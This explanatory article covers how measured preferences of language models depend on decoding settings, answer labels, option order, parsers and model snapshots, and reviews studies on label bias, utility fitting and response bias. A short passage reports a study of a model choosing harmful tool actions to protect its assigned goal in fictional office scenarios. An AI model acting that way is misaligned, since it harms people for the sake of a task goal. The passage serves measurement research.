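# How API version, decoding settings and answer labels change the measured preferences of language models

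## How a preference is read from a language model

A large language model is a program that takes text and calculates what is likely to follow it. Developers train such models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers give the trained models survey questions, moral dilemmas and choices between outcomes, and publish the answers as the models' opinions, values or preferences. A more cautious term is "elicited preference", which means what a model's answers to choice or rating questions suggest it favours, without any claim about its inner states.

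To measure how much a language model favours one thing over another, researchers write a prompt, choose labels for the options and set how the program selects its words. They then extract a choice from each reply and combine many choices into a score. A change to any part of this procedure can change the score.

For example, a researcher might write a prompt about a town that has money for only one project. The researcher lists "Option A: a new library" and "Option B: a new park", asks which the model would prefer, and requests a reply of only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, a question that allows only one of the listed options as an answer. The two letters are label tokens, which stand for the options in the reply. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a template of this kind in *Utility Engineering* to compare 500 outcomes, and later researchers have borrowed it.

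### From scores to an answer

A model handles text in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. After the prompt it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. "A" and "B" get scores, and so do "The", "Sure" and many thousands of others. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number the researcher can usually set. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

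With two labels the formula becomes much simpler. Let X be the option of interest, and let g be the score of its label minus the score of the other label. Dividing top and bottom by exp(z(X)/T) leaves

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)) = σ(g/T)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the gap is zero. The result is X's share of the probability that falls on the two labels, whatever the other tokens receive. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, use this form to measure how a model resolves conflicts between a goal and a harm.

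Suppose the library's label scores 21 and the park's label 20, so that g is 1 in favour of the library. With these scores, the library's probability is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. For a single prompt, temperature therefore changes how strong the elicited preference looks but cannot move it across 50%.

The program next draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. Temperature 0 requests greedy decoding, since the formula cannot divide by zero, but identical requests at that setting can still return different answers. Under greedy decoding, the library's 73% becomes "A" every time, and the result would be the same if the gap between the scores were 0.1 or 10. Another common setting, top-p, keeps tokens in order of decreasing probability until their combined probability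 reaches a threshold p, and discards the rest before the draw. With the library at 73%, a threshold of 0.7 keeps only "A", so the park is never chosen, while a threshold of 0.9 keeps both labels.

All of this describes a single token. If a model writes reasoning before it answers, the program samples every token of that reasoning too, and the gap between "A" and "B" at the end depends on the reasoning. The share of library answers is then an average over many possible gaps.

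### From the reply back to an option

A parser, usually a short piece of code, has to translate the reply "A" into a choice of the library. Careful researchers also ask the question with the park listed first, so that each option carries each label equally often. This is called counterbalancing, and it requires the parser to track which order each prompt used.

Models do not always reply in the requested format. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which a parser that takes the first character would record as A. They address this by starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", so that a label naturally comes next.

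A bad parser can greatly reduce measured accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave four-option science questions to five small models with downloadable weights. With ordinary prompts, the models averaged between 71% and 90% correct. When the prompt asked for reasoning first but the parser still checked only the first character, accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%, because the replies began with words like "Let" or "First". Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" recovered about 94% of the loss on average.

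These questions had right answers, and the models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), but parsing errors may matter more when measuring preferences. All five models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, which was reason to suspect the parser. A misread preference is harder to notice because nobody knows beforehand which option the model favours.

### Three ways to take the reading

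Researchers treat different parts of the output as the answer. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes methods that extract token probabilities, methods that restrict the reply to the listed options, and methods that let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. For the library question, these methods measure the probability of the first answer token, count sampled one-letter answers, and classify free text, respectively.

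The first-token readout gets the whole distribution from one request, with no sampling noise. It also detects shifts that leave the chosen answer unchanged, such as a rise in that answer's probability from 55% to 95%. However, it requires access to the probabilities, which not every company provides. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning with fables, could obtain the 20 most probable tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o but no probabilities from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it covered.

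Reading a preference from label probabilities also requires deciding whether to rescale them so that the valid labels sum to 100%, and papers do not always report this choice. Suppose "A", the label for the library, has a probability of 10%, "B" has 5%, and the word "I" has most of the remainder. After rescaling, the library gets 67%, although 85% of replies would begin with neither label. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the effect of rescaling on a related quantity, calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. In their most extreme case, rescaling to the valid labels reduced the error from 0.891 to 0.066.

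Some researchers ignore the answer letters and score the text of each option. *JET* (2026) multiplies the unadjusted probabilities of the successive tokens in the answer, without any sampling. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model further on running text. Its letter answers to a four-option control set were then no better than chance, but scoring the option texts still found the right answer in 70% to 72% of cases. However, common phrases score well after almost any prompt. When the researchers corrected for this, an apparent gain of 5 percentage points in the match between the model's answers and those of human participants disappeared.

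Counting sampled answers requires only the model's replies, so it works with almost any model, but the estimates contain sampling noise. If the true share for the library is 73%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten independent answers and about 4 with a hundred.

Free text allows answers that a forced choice excludes, such as a refusal or a proposal to build something smaller on both sites. But the replies then have to be classified, which introduces errors. Jaipersaud and Creager used a language model to label the behaviour of simulated office agents as harmful, refusing or neither. One of them checked 30 cases from the most complex setting by hand and agreed with the model's label in 25.

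### Do the readings agree?

The best-known test of whether first-token probabilities match a model's written answers is now mainly of historical interest. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 opinion questions to six Llama 2 and early Mistral models, ten times each with the options shuffled. They used a classifier, which was right 99% of the time on held-out replies, to identify the option chosen in each written reply. They then compared that option with the label that had the highest first-token probability. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

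Refusals explain much of the mismatch between first-token and text answers. The smallest model declined about half of the questions, and a first-token ranking can easily miss a refusal that starts with an ordinary word. But refusals don't explain all of it. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the first-token readout of the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, while its text answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that text answers were more robust than first-token probabilities to changes in the question, except where the two already matched.

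Readouts still differ in newer models. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million simulated survey answers with ten configurations of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models. They labelled the options with letters or full texts and reversed their order, then measured how well the answers agreed across these changes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, replies restricted to a valid option 0.74 and classified free text 0.76. The models were predicting how particular people would answer, so these figures are more about the stability of the readouts than about the models' own preferences. The results are more mixed in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), where two readouts agreed on the direction of an effect in all six comparisons of content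 but diverged in four of the six comparisons of location.

Jaipersaud and Creager provide the closest recent check on preferences themselves, using a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In one experiment, the model first answered with a label and then had to call a software tool that either carried out the harm or declined it. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after giving the harmful label and about 3% of the time after giving the refusal label. This agreement is nearly perfect, but the label was already in the transcript when the model acted, so the experiment tests whether a model follows through on an answer it has given.

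A second experiment dropped that link. Across 94 conflicts set in short fictional scenarios, the rate for the harmful option was 37.5% in the first-token readout, 47.8% when the model described its next step in a sentence, and 73.8% when it had to issue a tool call. Excluding replies that took neither option raises the last two figures to 52.1% and 84.9%. How large these differences would be in the leading models of 2026 is an open question, and outsiders cannot study it fully where a company withholds token probabilities.

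### From many choices to a utility

A single comparison yields a percentage. With a third project, say a swimming pool, and many more after it, researchers want one scale for all of them, and they use statistical models of paired comparison that are much older than language models. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a score θ(i) and sets

P(i over j) = σ(θ(i) − θ(j))

A computer fits the scores to the observed choices. If the library beats the park 73% of the time and the park beats the pool 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1. The library and the pool then differ by about 2, which means the library should beat the pool 88% of the time. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary.

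The Thurstone model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, treats the utility of an option as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. The option with the higher draw is chosen, so choices are less predictable when an option has a wide distribution.

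In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) measured the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. He wrote 144 classroom scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked the model about each pair ten times at temperature 1, five times in each order. He used the share of the ten answers that favored a scenario as its preference probability, then fitted a Thurstone model to turn the probabilities into utilities. The utilities matched the direction of 92.79% of the observed preferences, and 99.78% of the sampled triplets had no cycle (x beats y, y beats z and z beats x).

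Both statistical models attribute inconsistent choices to noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using data from seven open-weight models. They test a rule stricter than the absence of cycles. With a single ranking and the same kind of noise for every option, if i beats j 90% of the time and j beats k 90% of the time, then i must beat k at least 90% of the time. If i beats k only 60% of the time, the choices break this rule without forming a cycle, so a low count of cycles like Autenrieth's does not show that there is a single ranking. Nearly all combinations of model and task broke the rule by more than chance allows, and violations persisted when the prompt and option order were held fixed.

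The test is less informative about a Thurstone model with a separate spread for each option, since unequal spreads alone can produce such a pattern. But Chawla and colleagues also found cycles, which no choice of spreads can explain. Asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. They instead model the choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings. On these dilemmas, the mixture needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and only one for Gemma 4 31B. A single list of utilities may therefore be a fair summary of Gemma's preferences but an average over incompatible orderings for DeepSeek-R1.

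The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form as the two-option softmax. If the difference between the two labels' scores depended only on the options, the fitted utilities would be the underlying scores divided by the temperature, T. Halving the temperature would then double every difference in utility without changing the ranking, so utilities from studies at different temperatures are on different scales.

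### Which model gave the answer

Autenrieth reports the model he measured as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 because "GPT-5.1" does not fully identify it. The full name refers to a snapshot, a model version with a fixed and usually dated identifier. An alias is a name, usually shorter and undated, that the company can point at a newer snapshot. Two researchers who send the library question to the same alias months apart may be testing different models.

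The serving provider is whoever runs the model and returns its replies. For a closed model, this is the developer or a cloud company licensed by it, and researchers reach the model through an API, an interface for sending requests from code. Many companies may offer the same open-weight model with different software, numerical precision or default settings. Researchers can also run such a model themselves, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did, and then report the software, number format and graphics card.

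A different API version can mean a different snapshot, which computes different values of z for the same prompt, and every later step uses those values. Answer labels also affect the scores, because the model scores the tokens "A" and "B", which stand for a library and a park. Labels matter again when the parser translates the letter back into an option. Decoding settings affect how a token is chosen from the scores. They have no effect on a one-token readout computed at a fixed temperature of 1 and some effect on a count of sampled letters. When the model writes free text or reasons before it answers, they affect every word.

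## Survey questions and the pull of the answer letter

If a model tends to answer "A" regardless of the question, a researcher who lists libraries as option A will report that the model favours libraries. This tendency to choose one label regardless of the option attached to it is called label pull. Position pull is the tendency to choose the first or last option regardless of its content. In an ordinary list, the first option is also option A, so researchers cannot use a single ordering to distinguish between label pull, position pull and a preference for the option itself.

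Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured both pulls with 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover topics such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. They tested 43 models ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and several generations of Llama. Each prompt labeled the options A, B and so on. For each valid letter, they recorded the probability that it would be the model's first token, then rescaled these probabilities to sum to 100%.

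A language model has no sex or health insurance, so these answers are not preferences in any ordinary sense. The survey was useful because the Census Bureau publishes the answers of about 3.2 million people, and because other researchers were already using the same kind of prompt to compare models' answers to opinion polls with those of human groups.

The comparison used normalized entropy, which is 1 when every option is equally likely and 0 when one option gets all the probability. Among people, it varies greatly between questions. Answers about sex split almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers "No" when asked about giving birth in the past year. For any one model, entropy varied much less. It rose with model size, which made the researchers suspect that the models were responding to the format more than to the content.

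### Separating the letter from the position

The first test kept the letters in alphabetical order and put the option texts in every possible order (or a large sample of orders, for long lists and for OpenAI's models). The researchers defined A-bias as the average probability of "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. With two options, each text appears under "A" half the time, so a model with no pull toward "A" would average 50% and have an A-bias of zero, while a model that always answers "A" would score 0.5. All the models showed substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not noticeably reduce it.

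However, "A" still came first in every prompt. In a second experiment with five families of open models, the researchers shuffled the letters as well. The question about sex then had four versions, because either answer could come first and either could be labelled "A". The researchers collected 3,000 responses per model and question, and calculated how much probability went to each letter and, separately, to each position. They used statistical tests to compare both distributions with an even split.

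Most questions showed both significant label pull and significant position pull. Label pull was more common than position pull, and it was also stronger, especially in the smaller models. Position pull was less common in larger models, while label pull was common at every size. With 3,000 responses, the tests could detect quite small effects, so a significant result in a large model does not mean that the letter decided the answer.

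The researchers suspected that models favour the label "A" because it is also a common first word in English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which starts sentences even more often. Small models then favoured "I" over "A". Since the options had not changed and the shuffling ruled out position, the result supports the explanation for small models, but it is weaker evidence about larger ones.

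To reduce label pull, the researchers tried twelve letters that are about equally common, including R, S, N and L. The share of questions with significant label pull fell somewhat, but position pull rose substantially in models of all sizes. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports a similar effect when models write multiple-choice questions themselves. Without option letters, the models put the correct answer first more often. Neutral labels are therefore not a substitute for varying the order of the options.

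### What remained of the opinions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues average a model's answers over all the shuffled orders and call the result the adjusted response. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the adjusted responses were close to an even split on every question, regardless of model size. Most of the earlier differences between these models had come from the answer labels and the order of the options.

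Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers did not consistently move towards the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its adjusted answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This affects claims about whose opinions a model shares. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models agreed most with lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the same polls, these were the income, political and religious groups whose answers were closest to an even split, so a program that answered at random would have resembled them too. The pattern also held in international surveys covering about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations.

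But an even average does not prove that a model is indifferent. Suppose a model would choose the library 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) if the labels had no effect, and the letter "A" multiplies the odds of whatever option it labels by 20. The model then chooses the library 98% of the time when it is option A and 13% when it is option B. The average is 56%, with a normalized entropy of 0.99, which almost hides the preference. The near-even results are therefore weak evidence of indifference in the smallest models, where label pull was strongest. They are stronger evidence for the larger base models, which had less label pull and still averaged close to an even split.

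### Locating the bias in multiple-choice tests

The pull is easier to measure on questions with right answers, because researchers know which option a model should choose. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave three such tests to 20 models. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored 53.1% with the original answer positions, 68.2% when every correct answer was option A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was option D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when every correct answer was option C, and the favoured letter differed even between models of the same family.

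To measure the imbalance, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four figures. It should be close to zero for a model that favors no label or position. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points.

The researchers then shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter now appeared in every position, so an imbalance caused only by position should have averaged out between the letters, but it only fell from 5.5 to 5.1. When they instead removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the imbalance fell to 1.0. Together, these results show that most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias came from the label tokens. Other labels did not reliably help. The imbalance was 3.8 with the digits 1 to 4 and 8.1 with letters in parentheses.

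The evidence is less clear for the open models. When the researchers removed the letters, they also changed how they read the models' answers, comparing the probabilities of the full option texts, adjusted for length. Removing the letters increased the imbalance in some models, including one Llama 2 model that went from 7.5 to 9.6. Position pull therefore exists but varies from model to model. Removing the letters also reduced accuracy, by about 2 percentage points on average on MMLU and 7 on a test of common sense, so Zheng and colleagues advised against it.

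### Estimating a label prior and dividing it out

Their alternative, PriDe, estimates how much probability a model gives each label regardless of content, which they call the prior, and then removes it. The method assumes that the observed probability of a label is proportional to a product:

P_observed(label) ∝ P_prior(label) × P_content(option under that label)

The first step is to ask a small sample of the questions, say 5%, several times each while rotating the options. A question with four options needs four versions, so that every option appears once under every label.

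Next, for each label, the method averages the logarithm of its probability over the n versions. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Because every label has carried every option exactly once, the options contribute the same total to each label. That shared total drops out when the softmax function rescales the averages into probabilities:

P_prior(label) = softmax( (1/n) Σ log P_observed(label in version r) )

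The sum runs over the versions, r = 1 to n. The researcher averages these priors over the sampled questions to get a single prior for the model. The researcher then asks each remaining question once, in its normal order, divides each label's probability by that label's prior, and rescales the results to sum to 100%.

In the library example, "A" receives 98.4% when it stands for the library and 87.0% when it stands for the park, which leaves "B" with 1.6% and 13.0%. Averaging the logarithms of each letter's probabilities gives a prior of about 95% for "A" and 5% for "B", the 20-to-1 pull assumed earlier. Dividing the first pair of probabilities (98.4% and 1.6%) by this prior gives a ratio of 3 to 1, or 75% for the library, compared with 56% from the simple average.

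With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs only 1.15 times as many requests as asking each question once, while rotating every question needs four times as many. It reduced the imbalance of the 30-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU from 8.5 to 3.6, close to the 3.2 that full rotation achieved. But a prior estimated on some questions can overcorrect others, and the imbalance of Llama 2 70B, which started at only 4.1, rose to 5.7.

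The prior can be estimated without right answers, so the method could be applied to preferences. Checking it would be harder, since there is no accuracy to compare across labels. The method also assumes that a label multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question, and Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again when the subject changes. The letters stay in their usual order throughout, so the prior combines the pull of the letter with the pull of its position.

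Remedies are also limited by access, since some hosted models return text without probabilities. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy for these models. That is slightly too strong, because Zheng and colleagues approximated GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities by sampling 100 answers. But sampling 100 answers for each version of a question would often cost more than rotating the options in every question.

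### Newer models and near ties

These experiments used models that are several generations old, and newer models do better on questions with right answers. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports large fluctuations in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters when the correct answer changes position, and much smaller ones in larger models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in almost all models. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same request had only lowered the imbalance on MMLU from 5.5 to 4.5.

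Preference measurements may not have improved as much as exam results. Suppose a label adds 0.5 to an option's score at temperature 1. If the model already favours the option by 5 points, as it might with a fact it knows well, the label raises the option's probability from 99.3% to 99.6%. If the model has no preference, the label raises it from 50% to 62%. Preference studies often include near ties, both in yes/no verdicts and in the paired choices used to fit utilities.

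### Training a preference for a number

Labels can also distort the measured effect of training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, selected poll questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on answers to these questions, varying the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. The agreement score was the share of a model's answers that matched the first group's majority, counting only answers that matched one of the two majorities.

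The options had number labels in both training and the main evaluation. Before training, the base models gave the first option the highest score on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The researchers reasonably declined to interpret this pattern as a set of values.

After training, the researchers asked the questions again with different prompts. Two rewordings, one of which asked for the model's "own view", made little difference. Replacing the numbered answer labels with letters had a larger effect. The range of agreement scores across training mixtures, which can be at most 1, shrank by 0.04 to 0.19 in models that had only learned to imitate the answers. It shrank by 0.31 to 0.60 in models that then went through preference optimization or reinforcement learning, so much of the measured training effect depended on the type of label.

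Reversing the order of the options, while still numbering them upwards from 1, had an even more serious effect. In most cases it reversed the effect of training, so the more a model had trained on one group's answers, the less it appeared to agree with that group.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned preferences for the labels. Many poll options run along a scale, so a higher number can mean stronger or weaker agreement. On the religion questions used for training, the first group's majority answer had the higher number 67% of the time. A model could learn to give some of that group's answers by favouring high numbers.

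Results from an unrelated task support this explanation. WinoGrande is a language test with two numbered options, and "1" is correct about half the time. Within pairs of models trained towards opposite groups, the share of "1" answers differed by up to 65 percentage points. On MMLU, where the options had letters, the models chose each option about equally often.

The researchers conclude that training amplifies imbalances in the opinions a model learns from, whichever prompt template is used. Results from the two rewordings support that conclusion, but results from the reversed lists do not. Part of the apparent change of opinion was probably a change in which number the models favoured.

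The problem also appeared in the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the three models, which had not been trained on polls. On average, they chose a different option from a reversed list than under another prompt on 47% to 51% of questions. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the figures are not estimates for the leading ones.

### Response bias across 56 models

Personality questionnaires, unlike most opinion polls, include a check on whether people answer based on the content of the items. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, so someone who answers based on content should agree with one and disagree with the other.

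Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate traits from response bias, a tendency towards one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire and a set of risk-preference scales and tasks to 56 instruction-tuned models. Ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. With F as a model's average answer to forward items, R as its average answer to reverse items, and m as the midpoint of the scale, the estimates are:

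trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A respondent who averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. If a researcher used only forward items, the two would look equally neurotic.

The researchers then calculated the correlation, ρ, between F and R across respondents. Differences in the trait make ρ negative, and differences in bias make it positive. The share of variation between respondents due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across the five personality traits, response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

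Five models gave the same number for every item, but they do not explain the result. Without them, the share estimated from the correlations would still be roughly 78% to 87%.

These percentages describe differences between models and do not mean that bias determines over 80% of any one model's answers. If developers train their models towards similar personalities, the trait varies less between models and the share due to bias rises, even if no model becomes more biased. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias was about the size of the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are tentative because they include only ten proprietary models.

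Meyer and colleagues found more bias on average in the risk measures than in the personality scales, though they did not calculate the same variance shares for the risk measures. Some of the risk tasks involve choosing between lotteries. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a bias towards answering "B" looks like a preference for risk.

Bias toward one answer can make a questionnaire look more reliable. When all the items point the same way, a model that keeps answering "4" produces very consistent scores. Across 29 scales and tasks, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of answers was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced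 scales and tasks, the models' consistency fell to about zero.

Response bias is broader than label pull. A model that always answers "4" might favour the digit, its place in the list or the word "agree", and the keying method does not distinguish between these. Reversing the scale for every item did not remove the pattern. Meyer and colleagues propose reversing it for half the items within a questionnaire, which would balance the labels without rewriting any questions, but they have not tested this. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) have models rate a large set of words. Their statistical model splits the ratings into what models share, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and its reactions to particular words.

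## Choices between two outcomes and the order in which they appear

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.), which reported that large models have coherent values, used counterbalancing, presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders. If a model answers "A" both times, this method records an even split. Researchers disagree about whether such a split means that the model is indifferent between the outcomes or that its preference is too weak to overcome a tendency to answer "A".

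### From paired answers to utilities

The 500 outcomes in the main experiments range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each prompt has the same form as the library question, but presents the two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues gave these prompts to 18 open and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

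In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. If a model chose the kayak nine times out of ten when it was option A and three times out of ten when it was option B, its pooled preference for the kayak would be 60%.

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstone model. They then added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the model. This method predicted choices better than asking the same number of questions about random pairs. It also concentrated the questions on near ties, where a label has the most influence on the answer.

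The main evidence for coherence is how the results changed with model size. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the estimated probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest ones. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' preferences more accurately in pairs left out of the fit. Linear models could predict the utilities from the networks' internal activations, and their predictions were more accurate for larger networks. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they get larger.

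### The robustness checks

To test whether the utilities depended on superficial features of the prompt, the researchers repeated the measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with five kinds of change. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation and spacing, rephrased the question, replaced the answer labels, and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The new labels included "1" and "2", "Red" and "Blue", "Alpha" and "Beta", and "X" and "Y".

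The reported correlations between the lists of mean utilities were high for every kind of change. Changing the temperature had almost no effect on the correlation (r above 0.99 in both models), while changing the number of samples mattered more, at least for GPT-4o. Across ten points in a growing software task, GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes had nearly flat trend lines, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

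These checks support the overall ranking, but they are a weak test of close comparisons. When a list includes both a free kayak and a global catastrophe, the largest differences largely determine the correlation. Even different respondents can have highly correlated utilities. In another experiment, the researchers had a model imitate US politicians, and the correlation was 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, compared with 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. Correlation also ignores scale, so every difference in utility could have doubled between temperatures despite a correlation above 0.99.

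The label check also can't rule out that individual answers depend heavily on the label. The standard procedure pools both orders, which largely cancels out any pull towards "A" or "Red" before the utilities are compared. The high correlations are still good evidence that counterbalancing works with different sets of labels.

### When the answer follows the letter

Soon after the paper appeared, critics on the social network X posted examples in which the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. Mazeika and colleagues added an appendix in which they agreed that the effect exists but reported finding it less often in larger models. In pairs without a clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They argued that models express indifference this way when a prompt forces them to choose.

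Their main example is a choice between money and a car. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders, so its choice changed with the order. The researchers also found that, across many models, utilities fitted with the two orders pooled predicted held-out choices better than utilities fitted without pooling. They consider this strong evidence that the order effects represent indifference.

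However, a bias towards the letter "A" that outweighs a weak preference could also explain both results. Let g be how strongly the model favours the money over the car, and let L be the amount that the letter "A" adds to the score of whichever option it labels. The money's lead is g + L when the money is option A and g − L when it is option B. If g is between −L and L, the model is more likely to answer "A" in both orders, even if g is not zero. Raising the sum of money to $10,000 or lowering it to $1,000 could move g outside this range.

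Pooling answers from both orders improves the fit of a Thurstone model, but this doesn't show that the language model is indifferent between the outcomes. A Thurstone model has no term for the answer letter, so it fits answers collected in a single order badly if the letter affects them. Pooling removes much of this distortion whether or not the language model is indifferent.

The noise in a Thurstone model is random, whereas an order effect recurs whenever the options appear in the same order. Some defenders of the paper argued that the model already allows for order as just another source of variation, but once answers from both orders are pooled, a pair for which a language model always answers "A" looks the same as a pair for which it picks at random.

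The two explanations predict different results. If the model is indifferent, it should choose each option equally often when sampling makes its answers vary, and a slight improvement to either option should be enough to make the model choose it in both orders. If the letter or position is hiding a weak preference, the model should choose the preferred option in slightly more than half of the varied answers, and a slight improvement to the other option may not change the most likely answer.

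### Robust, fragile and indifferent

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested the prediction about varied answers by asking GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between colours for a child's room and between résumés for a job. It compared the answers at temperature 0 with those at temperature 1. At temperature 1, sampling can reveal a preference hidden by the order of the options.

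They call a preference robust if the model chooses the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and still favours it at temperature 1. If the model instead chooses the same position in both orders at temperature 0, they call the preference fragile when one option wins more than half of the pooled answers at temperature 1, and the model indifferent when those answers split evenly.

The colour experiment had four quality levels, from "Ideal" to "Harsh", with one pair of colours per level for each model. In all 12 pairs, the model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0. Mazeika and colleagues would interpret all of these results as indifference. But at temperature 1, with 600 comparisons per pair, the models showed a statistically significant preference in eight of the 12 pairs. With a threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average.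 The models also showed a significant preference in five of the 12 résumé pairs.

These results are evidence against treating every order effect as indifference. Yin and colleagues conclude that order can make a model select an inferior option, meaning one that the same model chooses less often at temperature 1. The differences were mostly small. Where GPT-4o-mini had a significant colour preference, it chose the preferred colour only 55% or 56% of the time. In the clearest résumé case, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other, or about 60% of the time.

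The researchers deliberately selected similar options and rejected colour pairs in which the model consistently preferred one colour, so the share of fragile pairs also cannot be generalised to all paired choices.

However, a model may have a preference even when the result is not significant, because a strong pull toward one position can hide most of that preference in the pooled answers too. The researchers' test also treats all 600 answers as tosses of the same coin, although the order of the outcomes largely determines many of them. This overstates the random variation, so some of the remaining pairs may be fragile too.

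The models answered with the name of a colour or a candidate, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of position and cannot measure the effect of the letter "A". In the résumé task, though, the candidates' names served as labels and also influenced the choices. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. The researchers swapped the names while keeping the other personal details fixed to check that the name was responsible.

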